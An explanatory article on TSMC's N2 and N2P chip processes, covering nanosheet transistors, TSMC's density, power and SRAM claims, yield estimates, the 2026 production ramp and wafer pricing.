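# TSMC's N2 and N2P: its first chips with gate-all-around nanosheet transistors

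## Why TSMC moved from FinFETs to nanosheet transistors

N2 is a chip manufacturing process from the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the world's largest foundry, or maker of chips designed by other companies. TSMC began volume production on N2 in 2025, and N2P is an improved version. With N2, TSMC replaced the FinFET, the transistor it had used in all its leading processes since 2014, with the nanosheet transistor. A transistor is an electrical switch. A modern processor contains billions of them, nearly all alike, so changing their design affects how fast the whole chip runs and how much power it uses.

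A foundry makes chips on a wafer, a disc of silicon that is 300 millimetres across in advanced plants. It builds many copies of the same circuit side by side, then cuts the wafer into dies, each of which is the working part of one chip. A process node is one generation of this manufacturing technology, with its own transistor design, materials and minimum spacings.

### The name "2 nm"

Node names used to be measurements. Moore's *The Node Is Nonsense* traces them to two dimensions that were about equal for a long time: the gate length, which is the distance across the transistor's switching region, and half the spacing between neighbouring metal wires. Engineers shrank both by about 30 percent per generation, so each transistor took up about half the area (0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.5) and about twice as many fitted in the same space.

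Node names stopped matching the physical dimensions of chips in the mid-1990s. Transistors of the 130 nm node had 70 nm gates. When Intel introduced the FinFET at its 22 nm node in 2011, the gates were 26 nm long, half the wire spacing was 40 nm and the fins were 8 nm wide. For a "2.1 nm" node, the 2021 edition of the industry's International Roadmap for Devices and Systems projected 45 nm from one gate to the next and 20 nm between the closest wires. The foundries also have no shared standard for these spacings. All About Industries' *The 2-Nanometer Process and the Performance Trap* points out that "2 nm" can refer to three different combinations at three manufacturers. The "2" in N2 mainly indicates that the process comes after N3.

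### How a gate controls a channel

Current in a transistor flows from a source to a drain through a strip of silicon called the channel. The gate sits next to the channel, separated from it by a very thin insulator. A voltage on the gate draws mobile charge into the channel, which lets current flow. When that voltage is removed, the current should stop.

The drain's voltage also affects the channel. *The Last Silicon Transistor* (Ye, Ernst and Khare, 2019) describes how this effect grew as channels became shorter, until charge could leak from source to drain through the silicon furthest from the gate. Such a transistor never turns completely off, so it wastes power and heats the chip even when idle.

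The remedy was to make the channel thinner and put the gate on more sides of it. In the older planar transistor, the gate sits only on top of the channel. In a FinFET, the channel is a thin upright fin with the gate on three sides. According to TSMC's *Transistor Structure*, the company switched to FinFETs in 2014, with its 16 nm process, because planar transistors controlled short channels poorly. But the bottom of the fin still joins the silicon below, and some current leaks there. A nanosheet transistor replaces the fin with a stack of thin horizontal sheets, and the gate surrounds each sheet, so no part of the channel is further from the gate than half a sheet's thickness.

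The value of that control follows from a limit on how sharply a transistor can switch. Turning the gate off raises an energy barrier between source and drain, but electrons have a spread of thermal energies and a few still get over. Their number falls exponentially as the barrier rises. At best, then, the current below the turn-on point (the threshold voltage) varies as exp(qV/kT), where V is the gate voltage, q the charge of an electron, k Boltzmann's constant and T the absolute temperature. Cutting the current tenfold requires a change in gate voltage of

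(kT/q) × ln 10 ≈ 25.9 mV × 2.303 ≈ 60 mV

at room temperature. Engineers call this quantity the subthreshold swing. A transistor reaches 60 mV only if the gate alone sets the height of the barrier. Where the drain also pulls on it, the swing is larger. At 90 mV, for instance, a reduction of 100,000 times takes 450 mV of gate voltage, against 300 mV at the limit.

A smaller subthreshold swing, the gate voltage needed to change the current tenfold below threshold, lets a transistor run at a lower supply voltage, which largely determines its power use. *Transmission Engineering as a route to Subthermal Switching* (2015) derives switching power as αNCV²f, where N is the number of gates, α the fraction that switch, C the capacitance of each, V the supply voltage and f the clock frequency. Because the voltage is squared, lowering it by 10 percent reduces switching power by 19 percent. To keep the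 transistor fast at the lower supply voltage, however, designers must also lower the threshold voltage, and each 60 mV reduction increases leakage tenfold, or slightly less if the swing is worse. *An Improved Physics Based Numerical Model of Tunnel FET Using 2D NEGF* (2020) describes how the added leakage eventually cancels the saving in switching power. Nanosheets bring the swing close to its room-temperature limit of about 60 mV, but they don't lower that limit. TSMC reported a swing of 60.1 mV for N2, according to LaPedus (2024).

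### Fins come in whole numbers

Besides leakage, the FinFET had a problem with the current it carries when on. This current grows with the effective width of the channel, which is roughly the length of silicon outline that the gate touches. Within a process, the fins are all about the same height because taller ones would run into the wiring above, so a designer who wants more current has to add a fin. For its 3 nm generation, TSMC (2022) offered cells, the small ready-made circuits from which designers assemble logic, in combinations of three and two fins, two and two, or two and one.

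Shrinking the cells meant removing fins. *Entering nanosheet transistor era*, from the Belgian chip research centre imec, describes how transistors went from three fins to two and then towards one, while the remaining fins became taller and thinner to make up for the lost current. TechInsights' *TSMC Reveals 3nm Process Details* judged that this approach had reached its limit by 3 nm, because the fins could not be made any taller and a single-fin transistor has no fin that can be removed.

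Manufacturing variation limited how thin fins could be. At a conference in December 2024, according to Lammers's report, Victor Moroz of the design-software company Synopsys explained that patterning and etching set a fin's width, with a standard deviation of about 0.6 nm. Fins therefore can't be designed much thinner than 5.5 nm, because those that came out thinnest might collapse. A sheet's thickness depends instead on how much crystal the foundry grows, and varies by less than 0.2 nm.

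Stacking sheets can give the gate more contact with the channel than a fin does. Suppose a fin is 50 nm tall and 6 nm wide (illustrative figures, not TSMC's). The gate touches two sides and the top, 106 nm in all. Three sheets, each 30 nm wide and 5 nm thick, give 3 × 2 × (30 + 5) = 210 nm. Sheets 40 nm wide would raise the total to 270 nm, while sheets 15 nm wide would reduce it to 120 nm and leave less capacitance to charge at each switch. Ye and colleagues report that IBM has made stacks of three with sheets from 8 to 50 nm wide. Very narrow sheets are in effect wires, which leak little but also carry little current. That is why earlier gate-all-around designs with nanowires did not replace the FinFET.

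Most designers use this freedom by choosing from a set of predesigned cells. TSMC's NanoFlex offers short cells for small area and low power and tall cells for speed, and customers can mix them within one block of a chip (TSMC, 2024).

### Building the stack

Most chipmaking steps cut straight down into a surface or fill holes from above, but nanosheets also require the foundry to remove material from between layers and fill the gaps. Much of the FinFET process carries over, but imec counts four steps that needed new methods.

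The foundry first grows alternating crystal layers of silicon and silicon-germanium on the wafer. The silicon will become the sheets, and the silicon-germanium is only a placeholder between them. The two crystals have slightly different atomic spacings, which puts the stack under stress. Researchers have grown 19 layers, but stress and capacitance make far fewer preferable. The foundry then etches the stack into tall, narrow ridges. These can lose their shape in later steps, but imec found that a protective liner and less heat prevented the damage.

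The foundry lays a temporary gate across each ridge where the real one will go, then etches away the ridge on either side of it, exposing the ends of the layers. Next it forms the inner spacer, which imec considers the most complex step of all. An etchant cuts a short way sideways into the silicon-germanium but not the silicon, and the foundry fills the small cavities with insulator. This insulator will later separate the gate from the source and drain and control the unwanted capacitance between them, so the etch has to stop at the right depth in every layer.

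The foundry then grows the source and drain from the exposed ends of the silicon sheets. Next it removes the temporary gate and etches away the rest of the silicon-germanium, leaving the sheets suspended between source and drain. The etch must remove nearly all the germanium without roughening the silicon, and the freed sheets must not stick to one another.

The last step is to form the gate around each sheet. Atomic layer deposition, in which gases react on every exposed surface to form one atomic layer at a time, coats even the undersides, first with insulator and then with metal. The gap between sheets leaves little room for these coatings, but narrowing it further can help. When imec reduced the gap from 13 nm to 7 nm, circuit performance improved by 10 percent.

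### Samsung goes first

TSMC could have attempted the move to nanosheets one generation earlier, at 3 nm. In April 2020, *TSMC 3nm Process Packs 250 Million Transistors Per Square Millimeter* (TechPowerUp, 2020) reported that the company would keep FinFETs for that generation because the technology was mature. That August, TSMC added that the predictability of FinFETs would help it deliver on time. In *Where are my GAA-FETs?*, Cutress (2020) interpreted this as favouring large customers who depend on a steady schedule, which TSMC could not guarantee with a first generation of gate-all-around transistors.

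Samsung, by contrast, announced initial production of 3 nm gate-all-around chips on 30 June 2022, for "high performance, low power computing" (Samsung, 2022). TechInsights found its first example a year later, in a cryptocurrency-mining machine. The chip contained no SRAM, the fast memory built into nearly every processor, and *TSMC Goes Big, Samsung Small at 3 nm* (TechInsights, 2023) interpreted the omission as a way to reduce the risk of defects. Samsung therefore led in selling gate-all-around chips, but with a product much easier to manufacture than a phone processor. Mark Li, an analyst at Bernstein, had already argued in an interview for Patterson's *TSMC Commits to Nanosheet Technology at 2 nm Node* (2022) that Samsung's early move drove customers such as Qualcomm and Nvidia towards TSMC.

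TSMC unveiled N2 on 16 June 2022, two weeks before Samsung's announcement. N2 would use nanosheets, and TSMC planned to start production in 2025. The company promised 10 to 15 percent more speed than N3 at the same power, or 25 to 30 percent less power at the same speed. Kevin Zhang, the executive who briefed Patterson, said energy efficiency was the main reason for the move.

### Backside power moves to A16

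Besides the new transistors, the other large change under discussion was to the wiring. On a conventional chip, power and signals both reach the transistors from above, sharing limited space in more than a dozen layers of metal. The narrow wires and vertical connections resist the current, so the transistors receive less voltage than the supply provides. In a processor that draws 1,000 watts at 0.7 volts, the current is about 1,430 amperes. A resistance of only 20 millionths of an ohm then lowers the voltage by 29 mV, about 4 percent of the supply, and raising the supply voltage to compensate increases switching power by about 8 percent.

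Backside power delivery brings in current from beneath the transistors through separate short, thick wires, leaving the space above for signal wires. This requires a longer manufacturing sequence, which TSMC outlined for its A16 process at the VLSI Symposium (2026): flipping the wafer, thinning the silicon, making contacts to the transistors from behind, and then building metal layers on that side too.

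TSMC's plans for this feature changed more than once. *TSMC Unveils N2 Process Node* (Shilov, 2022) listed it as part of N2, though TSMC left it out of its press release. By April 2023 it was part of N2P, according to *TSMC Outlines 2nm Plans* (Shilov, 2023), and a month later TSMC said the feature would make chips 10 to 12 percent faster and their logic 10 to 15 percent smaller. In April 2024 TSMC moved it from N2P to A16, a separate process. TSMC claimed that A16 would be 8 to 10 percent faster than N2P at the same voltage and up to 10 percent denser across a whole chip.

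TSMC did not publicly explain the change at the time. Shilov (2024), in *TSMC's 1.6nm Technology Announced for Late 2026*, suspected that the reasons were cost and complexity. TSMC's version connects the power wiring directly to each transistor's source and drain, which saves the most area of the three known approaches but is the hardest to make. In Tom's Hardware's *TSMC SVP Kevin Zhang opens up on process technology development*, Zhang later gave a commercial reason for keeping two kinds of process. He said phone chips do well enough with power from the front, while data-centre chips that draw a kilowatt or more benefit from the new wiring, which requires significant new design work. Hutcheson (2026), in *The Chip Insider*, sees the change as a way to manage risk, since TSMC can master the new transistor in N2 before adding the new wiring in A16.

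These explanations are compatible, and TSMC's schedule supports them better than it supports a simple technical delay. According to *TSMC Shares More Info on 2nm* (Shilov, 2023), TSMC expected in May 2023 to offer N2P with backside power in late 2026 or early 2027. A year later it scheduled A16, which has backside power, for the second half of 2026. Backside power kept roughly the same date, and customers who did not want to pay for it or redesign their chips around it could use N2P without it.

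N2 itself kept its power wiring on the front, with improvements. New capacitors on the chip, which steady the supply when many transistors switch at once, hold more than twice as much charge per unit of area as TSMC's previous type. Copper replaces aluminium in the layer that distributes connections across the top of the chip, cutting its sheet resistance by 30 percent. LaPedus reports that designers can choose among six threshold voltages spread over 200 mV. At 60 mV per tenfold change in leakage current, the fastest transistors leak about 2,000 times as much as the least leaky.

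## The density, power and yield claims for N2 and N2P

TSMC gave its fullest technical account of N2 at the International Electron Devices Meeting (IEDM), a leading annual conference on transistors, in December 2024, about a year before volume production. In the paper's abstract, available in TSMC's *Logic*, the company claimed 15 percent more speed or 30 percent less power than its 3 nm process, and more than 1.15 times the chip density. It gave an SRAM density of about 38 megabits per square millimetre (Mb/mm²). The subthreshold swing of 60.1 mV, almost at the physical limit, is also from this paper. N2 was then in risk production, the trial stage before volume production. TSMC had built a logic test chip with more than three billion gates, and the process had passed a 1,000-hour endurance test.

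The speed and power figures are the upper ends of the ranges that TSMC promised in 2022 and was still quoting in 2025. The baseline is N3E, the company's second 3 nm process, as TSMC said in an earlier announcement that Converge Digest published.

### More speed or less power

A chip can't have the full speed gain and the full power saving at once, because both come from the same improvement in the transistors. Suppose a processor made on N3E runs at 3 GHz and draws 10 watts. By TSMC's figures, the same design on N2 could run at 3.45 GHz and still draw 10 watts, or stay at 3 GHz and draw 7 watts. To save power, the designer lowers the supply voltage until the faster transistors slow to the old speed. A smaller voltage reduction gives part of the speed gain and part of the power saving.

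Published figures for the power saving vary more than those for speed. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC shares deep-dive details about its cutting edge 2nm process node* (2024) gave a range of 24 to 35 percent. Both figures come from a chart described by Semiconductor Digest, in which TSMC compared N2's high-density cells with N3E cells that combine two-fin and one-fin transistors, over a range of supply voltages. The power saving was 35 percent at the higher voltages and 24 percent at the lower ones, with the headline 30 percent in between, while the speed gain stayed at 14 to 15 percent.

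A rough calculation shows why the saving should vary when the speed gain hardly does. Switching power varies as V²f, so the saving depends on how far the designer can lower the voltage. At high voltages a transistor's speed responds weakly to voltage, so a designer who gives back 15 percent of speed can lower the voltage a good deal. If voltage has to rise in proportion to frequency, power rises with the cube of frequency, and the saving is

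1 − 1/1.15³ ≈ 34 percent.

At low voltages, speed is much more sensitive to voltage, so the same 15 percent speed gain allows only a small voltage reduction. If voltage rises with the square root of frequency, power rises with the square of frequency, and the saving is 1 − 1/1.15² ≈ 24 percent. The exponents are illustrative, but the savings they give are close to both ends of TSMC's range. The saving for a phone chip that runs mostly at low voltage should therefore be closer to a quarter than a third.

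TSMC also claimed a 20 percent speed gain and 75 percent lower standby power at a very low voltage, 0.5 volts, according to Gianfagna (2024) in *TSMC Unveils the World's Most Advanced Logic Technology at IEDM*. Accounts of the talk differ on the baseline. Tom's Hardware took the comparison to be with FinFETs, while Gianfagna attributed the gains to continued improvement of the process and devices, which could mean a comparison with earlier versions of N2.

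Some of N2's speed comes from its wiring. TSMC now makes the gate contact from tungsten without the usual barrier layer, which takes up space and conducts poorly. According to Tom's Hardware, this cut the contact's resistance by 55 percent and raised the frequency of a ring oscillator, a loop of switches used to measure speed, by about 6.2 percent. TSMC also patterns the lowest layer of metal wires with one exposure instead of several, which reduced the capacitance of standard cells by nearly 10 percent. *TSMC N2 + Next-Gen SoIC, Intel EMIB-T, Meta 3D Stacked Memory* (Koch and Patel, 2025) takes these details as evidence that new materials now matter more to progress than finer patterning.

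TSMC's claims are based on measurements. All About Industries notes that such figures come from test chips and ring oscillators. A finished processor may gain less, because it also spends time and power on long wires, memory and communication with other chips.

### How much smaller a chip becomes

At 1.15 times the chip density, an unchanged design needs 1/1.15 = 0.87 of its former area, so a 100 mm² chip would shrink to 87 mm². Chip designers once expected each new node to halve the area.

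The 13 percent applies to a particular kind of chip. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's 2nm N2 process node enters production this year* (2025), TSMC calculates chip density for a mixture of 50 percent logic, 30 percent SRAM and 20 percent analog circuits. For logic alone the gain over N3E is up to 20 percent, as Tom's Hardware's *TSMC begins quietly volume production of 2nm class chips* reported, while TSMC puts the SRAM gain at about 10 percent. Suppose that a 100 mm² chip has TSMC's mixture and that its analog circuits don't shrink at all. Its new area is

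50/1.2 + 30/1.1 + 20 ≈ 89 mm².

That is slightly short of the claim, so TSMC must be assuming that analog circuits shrink a little too. If SRAM takes up half the area and logic 30 percent, the same calculation gives 90.5 mm². Processors with large caches therefore gain less density from N2 than the headline figure. The claim can now be tested on finished chips.

Density also depends on the designer's mix of short and tall cells. NanoFlex, which TSMC added to the whole N2 family in April 2024, lets the designer choose that mix, according to *TSMC 2nm Update* (Shilov, 2024). The slowest chain of gates in a processor block sets the clock frequency for the whole block, and often only a small share of the gates belongs to these slow chains. The designer can use tall cells, which have room for wider sheets, on those chains and short cells elsewhere.

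Using some tall cells can add only a little area to a block. If a tall cell were 30 percent larger than a short one and a tenth of the cells were tall (illustrative figures), the block would grow by 3 percent. Lammers reported that Geoffrey Yeap, who led N2's development and presented the paper, said blocks with modest speed requirements could use NanoFlex to meet their power and density targets. TSMC measured its 14 to 15 percent speed gain on high-density cells, so a customer who wants more speed can add tall cells and give up some density.

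### Denser SRAM from the same cell

SRAM takes up much of a modern processor, and it had almost stopped shrinking by the 3 nm generation, so the 38 Mb/mm² that TSMC announced for N2 drew attention. Before the conference, Tom's Hardware's *SRAM scaling isn't dead after all* put the N2 memory cell, which stores one bit, at about 0.0175 µm², down from 0.021 µm² on N3E. At that size, 38 million cells would cover 0.665 mm² of each square millimetre, and the circuits that select, read and write the cells would take up the remaining third.

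That cell size, 0.0175 µm², is probably wrong. The paper in the conference proceedings gave no SRAM cell size. Two months later, at the International Solid-State Circuits Conference in February 2025, TSMC described a 38.1 Mb/mm² SRAM with a cell of 0.021 µm², according to an abstract in TSMC's *Memory*. Someone may have calculated the 0.0175 figure from N2's density by assuming that overhead had stayed constant. In the figures that Tom's Hardware listed, density multiplied by cell size is 0.67 for both N3 and N3E, and almost the same for N2.

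The N2 SRAM cell is no smaller than N3E's, and the extra density comes from shrinking the circuits around it. At TSMC's cell size of 0.021 µm² and a density of 38.1 Mb/mm², the cells fill 38.1 × 0.021 = 0.80 of the array, and overhead is down to about a fifth.

The new transistor made that possible. LaPedus (2025) explained in *Intel, TSMC Tout SRAM Breakthroughs At 2nm* that the cells in a column share a wire called a bitline, with the read and write circuits at its end. The memory reads a cell by detecting its current on the bitline, while all the other cells leak slightly onto the same wire. With too many cells, the combined leakage would hide the signal. FinFETs allowed at most 256 cells per bitline. Nanosheets have a higher ratio of on-current to off-current, so TSMC could have 512 cells share each bitline and its read and write circuits.

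Longer bitlines have more resistance and capacitance, which makes the furthest cells hard to write. TSMC placed some of the supporting circuits at the far end to help write to those cells. The density a customer gets depends on such design choices. For example, another TSMC design in 2 nm technology, with two supply voltages, reached 37.4 Mb/mm², according to the VLSI Symposium.

Data from the chip designer MediaTek also suggest that the SRAM cells themselves have nearly stopped shrinking. Ahmad, Wong and Nishball (2026), in *ISSCC 2026*, reported that logic area fell by 40 percent between TSMC's 5 nm process, N5, and N2. Over the same two generations, six-transistor high-current SRAM cells shrank by only 2 percent and eight-transistor ones by 18 percent. These high-current cells are faster and larger than the high-density cell in TSMC's 38.1 Mb/mm² array, but N2 did little to shrink either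 type.

Nanosheet transistors vary less in threshold voltage. Tom's Hardware reported that this lowered the minimum operating voltage of N2's SRAM by 30 to 35 mV for high-density arrays and about 20 mV for high-current ones. The memory could read and write reliably down to roughly 0.4 volts.

### What TSMC left out

The missing cell size was one of several omissions that drew criticism. Two months after the disclosure, Scotten Jones, an analyst at TechInsights, a company that takes chips apart to study them, complained in *IEDM 2025* (Jones, 2025) that TSMC had been presenting "marketing papers" at the conference for several years and had gone further with this one. The paper gave no pitches (the spacings between gates or wires, from which an outsider can calculate transistor density), and its performance graphs had relative scales without real units.

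Jones also noticed that TSMC had shown a bar chart of power efficiency by node in the talk and in one version of the paper, but not in the version in the proceedings. Using a copy he had kept, he set the 28 nm bar to 1, fitted values to the others, and compared them with the power improvements TSMC had announced for each generation. The two agreed from 28 nm to 10 nm, but from 7 nm onwards the chart showed larger gains. Between N3 and N2 it showed a 55 percent gain, while TSMC had announced 30 percent. Jones could not explain the difference and suspected that TSMC had removed the chart because of it.

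The difference may be partly arithmetic, though Jones does not discuss this. A chip that uses 30 percent less power for the same work does 1/0.70 = 1.43 times as much work per watt, a 43 percent gain in efficiency. A power saving of 35 percent, the highest in TSMC's voltage comparison, gives 1/0.65 = 1.54, or a 54 percent gain. The N2 bar may show efficiency at the most favourable voltage. TSMC has not confirmed this, and it would not by itself explain the differences at earlier nodes.

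Such questions are hard to settle from relative charts without units. Jones calculated that TSMC's announced power improvements from 28 nm to N2 multiply to less than a ninefold improvement. Gianfagna reported that TSMC claimed an improvement of more than 140 times in "energy-efficient compute" over the same span, but that figure presumably includes much more than the transistors. Jones still thought the paper described a process ready for production in 2025. He objected to how little outsiders could check, especially about density, which they could have calculated independently if the paper had given the pitches.

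### N2P and the later versions

TSMC designed N2P as a faster N2 that customers could adopt without redrawing their chips. In the IEDM abstract, TSMC described it as 5 percent faster, with "full GDS compatibility". GDS is a file format for chip layouts, so a layout made for N2 should also work on N2P, and an unchanged layout takes up the same area. By April 2025 TSMC was giving the following figures, which Tom's Hardware compiled:

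| Comparison | Speed at the same power | Power at the same speed | Chip density |
|---|---|---|---|
| N2 against N3E | 10–15% higher | 25–30% lower | 1.15× |
| N2P against N3E | 18% higher | 36% lower | 1.15× |
| N2P against N2 | 5–10% higher | 5–10% lower | no figure given |

N2 and N2P have the same density gain over N3E, so N2P improves on N2 only in speed or power. TSMC's speed figures are slightly inconsistent. If N2 were 15 percent faster than N3E and N2P another 5 percent faster, N2P would be about 21 percent faster than N3E. TSMC gives a total of 18 percent. With a 5 percent step from N2 to N2P, that implies N2 is about 12 percent faster than N3E, which is within the company's range but below the figure in its paper. TSMC may have used different test circuits for each comparison. A year earlier, its targets for N2P were less precise, at 15 to 20 percent more speed or 30 to 40 percent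 less power than N3E, according to AnandTech (2024).

Two later versions build on N2P, which TSMC scheduled for production in the second half of 2026. N2X, due in 2027, tolerates higher voltages and runs about 10 percent faster than N2P but uses more power. N2U, which TSMC (2026) plans for 2028, offers either 3 to 4 percent more speed or 8 to 10 percent less power than N2P, along with 2 to 3 percent denser logic.

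### From defects to yield

None of these gains is worth much if too few of the chips work. Yield depends on how many defects the process leaves on the wafer and on how large each chip is. In the simplest model, defects land at random, with an average of D per square centimetre. A chip of area A then has an average of A × D defects, and the chance that it has none is

yield = exp(−A × D).

At an illustrative 0.2 defects per cm², a 1 cm² chip would yield exp(−0.2) = 82 percent and an 8 cm² chip exp(−1.6) = 20 percent. AnandTech's *'Better Yield on 5nm than 7nm'* called any defect density below 0.5 good and reported that TSMC's 7 nm process had reached 0.09 three quarters after volume production began. At 0.09, the same two chips would yield 91 and 49 percent.

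Real yields for large chips are often better than this. Defects tend to cluster, which leaves more chips untouched, and designers can sell a chip with its faulty part disabled. But large chips still have much lower yields than small ones, and customers want more of them. Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* (2026) reported that TSMC expected shipments of dies over 500 mm² to grow sixfold between 2022 and 2026.

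TSMC's published yields for N2 are for a test circuit, a 256-megabit SRAM array. Foundries like such arrays because a failed bit shows where on the wafer to look for the fault. AnandTech reported that the average yield rose from about 35 percent in April 2023 to around 70 percent in March 2024, and that some batches exceeded 80 percent by that spring. According to Jones, TSMC reported an average above 80 percent and a peak above 90 percent at IEDM that December. Lammers heard Yeap give a peak of 95 percent "with no repair", without the spare rows or columns that can replace faulty ones in a commercial memory. Tom's Hardware reported that the average had passed 90 percent by April 2025.

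The 256-megabit array is much smaller than most processors. At 38.1 Mb/mm², it covers about 6.7 mm², so nearly 15 would fit in a square centimetre. If random defects caused every failure, a 90 percent yield on the array would correspond to about 1.6 defects per cm². A 1 cm² chip with the same defect density would yield 0.90¹⁵, or about 21 percent.

The 21 percent figure is not a reliable estimate for a real N2 processor. SRAM packs transistors more tightly than most logic does, some cells fail because their transistors are badly matched rather than damaged, and commercial chips can repair part of their memory. But a processor also contains logic, analog circuits and many more connections, any of which can fail in ways the array doesn't test. A processor can also work but miss its speed or power target. Jones called the results impressive for that stage of development but noted that yield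 has components an SRAM array does not capture.

The series is more useful as a record of progress. By the same formula, a rise in yield from 35 to 90 percent means the defect density fell from about 16 to 1.6 per cm² in two years.

Press reports of higher-level yields are harder to use. TrendForce's *TSMC Reveals N2 Nanosheet Details* (December 2024) relayed a report in Taiwan's *Liberty Times*, citing unnamed industry sources, that N2's yield in trial production had passed 60 percent. It is hard to judge the process from that figure without knowing the chip's size, because a 60 percent yield implies 0.5 defects per cm² for a 1 cm² chip but 1.0 for a chip half as large.

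TSMC has preferred to compare N2 with its own earlier processes. In April 2025 it showed a chart of defect density over time and said that N2's defect density, two quarters before mass production, was lower than that of N3, N5 and N7 at the same stage. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC discloses N2 defect density* (2025) noted that the N2 curve had started above N5's, then fallen steeply and closely followed N3's. TSMC attributed fast improvement to high volumes and a wide variety of products, which expose more kinds of fault sooner. According to Tom's Hardware, TSMC said at its 2026 symposium that N2's yield was improving faster than N3's had, despite the more complicated transistor.

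These comparisons are credible evidence that the move to nanosheets did not set TSMC back, but they do not include a yield figure for any product. *Business Activities*, in TSMC's annual report for 2025, says N2 development moved from "baseline consolidation" to "yield enhancement", but it also gives no figure.

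## Production, wafer prices and customers since late 2025

TSMC began volume production on N2 in the fourth quarter of 2025, as planned. It announced this only in a sentence on its website, which Tom's Hardware noticed in December. TSMC makes the wafers at two sites in Taiwan, Fab 20 at Baoshan in Hsinchu, beside the research centre where it developed the process, and Fab 22 in the southern city of Kaohsiung.

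Tom's Hardware reported that production started at Fab 22, although Fab 20 had seemed more likely to go first. Taiwan News, relaying the *Liberty Times*, also named Fab 22 as the main production site. In its *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), TSMC said both sites entered high-volume production during the quarter but did not say which was first. The accounts are consistent if Fab 22 started and Fab 20 followed before the end of December.

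TSMC normally starts a new process with phone chips and other small designs. For N2, it also prepared to make larger server and AI chips from the beginning, and planned to start five production lines, or fab phases, within about a year. Tom's Hardware pointed out that an earthquake or a contaminated tool at one site would then not stop all N2 production, and that running several lines at once produces more data on defects.

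### Output in 2026

A wafer goes through about 5,000 steps, so sales begin months after production does. TSMC listed no revenue from 2 nm in the first quarter of 2026. It attributed part of a rise in inventory, from 74 to 80 days, to the N2 ramp (*Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). Inventory reached 87 days in the second quarter. TSMC first reported 2 nm revenue that quarter, at 3 percent of wafer revenue (TSMC, 2026). The share was 8 percent in the third quarter, according to 张's *台积电法说会*, a Chinese transcript of the October earnings call.

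These shares allow a rough estimate of how many wafers TSMC sold. Eight percent of the third quarter's total revenue, $46.7 billion, is $3.7 billion. At a reported price of $30,000 a wafer, that would be about 41,500 wafers a month. But the 8 percent applies only to wafer revenue, and TSMC also earns money from packaging, testing and making masks. In 2025, by Tom's Hardware's figures, wafers brought in $103.7 billion of its $122.4 billion revenue, or about 85 percent. Packaging is growing faster than the rest of the company, so 84 percent is a reasonable assumption for 2026:

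0.08 × 0.84 × $46.7 billion ≈ $3.1 billion, or about 35,000 wafers a month.

TSMC rounds its percentages, so the actual number of wafers at that price could be between 33,000 and 37,000. A lower average price would mean a higher number.

| Quarter of 2026 | Total revenue | 2 nm share of wafer revenue | Estimated 2 nm revenue | Wafers a month at $30,000 | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $35.9 billion | none listed | – | – | 66.2% |
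| Second | $40.2 billion | 3% | $1.0 billion | 11,000 | 67.7% |
| Third | $46.7 billion | 8% | $3.1 billion | 35,000 | 66.4% |

Reported capacity is much higher. TSMC said that N2's first-year capacity would be 45 percent above that of its first 3 nm process. Tom's Hardware used this and earlier reports of about 60,000 wafers a month for the 3 nm process to estimate around 90,000 for N2 by the end of 2026. In August, TechNode's *TSMC's 2nm monthly capacity to reach 100,000 wafers* (2026) relayed a Chinese-language report of nearly 100,000. TSMC has not confirmed either number.

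A capacity of 90,000 and sales of 35,000 can both be right. The capacity figure is the number of wafers the fabs could start each month at the end of the year, while the sales figure is an average for July to September. Wafers started in the summer would mostly reach customers in the autumn or later, and two of the Kaohsiung lines were due to begin ramping only in the second half of the year.

In October, 金融界's *再涨价！消息称台积电先进晶圆价格2027Q1拟计划再上调6%~8%* (2026) cited a Korean report that all five 2 nm fabs were in full operation and that TSMC had raised its target for wafer orders by 15 to 20 percent. Tom's Hardware had expected the fifth line to start ramping only towards the end of the year, so "full operation" more likely means that all five were running than that all five were at full capacity.

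TSMC plans to more than double the annual capacity of the N2 family in 2027. This requires a smaller increase over the monthly capacity reached at the end of 2026, because capacity was still rising during that year. Suppose that it rose evenly from 20,000 wafers a month to 90,000 over 2026 (the first figure is illustrative). The year's total would be 660,000, and doubling it would take an average of 110,000 a month in 2027. In the spring, TSMC had shown a chart of capacity growing by about 70 percent a year through 2028. When an analyst asked about that rate in July, chief executive C.C. Wei said it was now "bigger", according to TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026).

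### Arizona and N2P

All N2 production so far is in Taiwan. TSMC puts its newest process there first so that the fabs can work closely with its researchers. Its first Arizona fab makes an older generation of chips, and the second will start making 3 nm chips in the third quarter of 2027. The third and fourth, both under construction, are for N2 and A16. Tom's Hardware expects N2 at the third fab "sometime later this decade".

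TSMC has said that Arizona will eventually hold about 30 percent of its capacity for 2 nm and more advanced processes. In July 2026 it added $100 billion to its investment there, for a total of $265 billion, to build packaging plants and more fabs for those processes. Wei said TSMC would probably build four or more additional fabs but gave no schedule. American customers will depend on Taiwan for N2 chips for several more years.

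It is less clear whether N2P has entered volume production, which was scheduled for the second half of 2026. In its prepared remarks in October, TSMC discussed the N2 ramp, the growth of the N2 family and the schedule for A14, the next generation, but did not mention N2P. The lines that make N2 can also make N2P, and TSMC reports revenue for "2-nanometer" as a whole, so its accounts would not show whether N2P production had started.

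### What a wafer costs

TSMC negotiates wafer prices with each customer and does not publish them. Large orders cost less per wafer. A price of $30,000 for an N2 wafer was already circulating in early 2025, when Jones argued that it was too high for average to high volumes. He had been in a similar dispute over 3 nm wafers, which customers insisted would cost $20,000 to $25,000. After production began, his company analyzed TSMC's accounts and estimated that the volume price was thousands of dollars below $20,000.

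Press reports have nevertheless kept citing $30,000 per wafer. In June 2025, TrendForce's *TSMC's 2nm Wafers Rumored to Soar to $30K Per Unit* repeated the figure from the *Commercial Times*. In August 2026, 董's *追随三星，台积电所有制程，涨价10~15%？* gave it as the starting price, 10 to 20 percent above N3's. The reports' agreement is weak evidence because they rely on unnamed sources and may be repeating one another. But Jones's estimate predates volume production and the severe shortage of 2026. A price near $30,000 is plausible, though the largest customers may pay less.

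For a chip designer, what matters is how the price compares with 3 nm. If a wafer goes from $20,000 to $30,000 and holds 1.15 times as much circuitry, the cost per transistor changes by a factor of

1.5 / 1.15 ≈ 1.30,

a rise of about 30 percent before yield. Each generation used to make transistors cheaper, so this would be a sharp break with the past. But the result depends heavily on the 3 nm price. TrendForce cited supply-chain sources who put 3 nm wafers at $25,000 to $27,000. From $26,000 to $30,000 the price rises by 15 percent, the same as the density, and the cost per transistor stays level.

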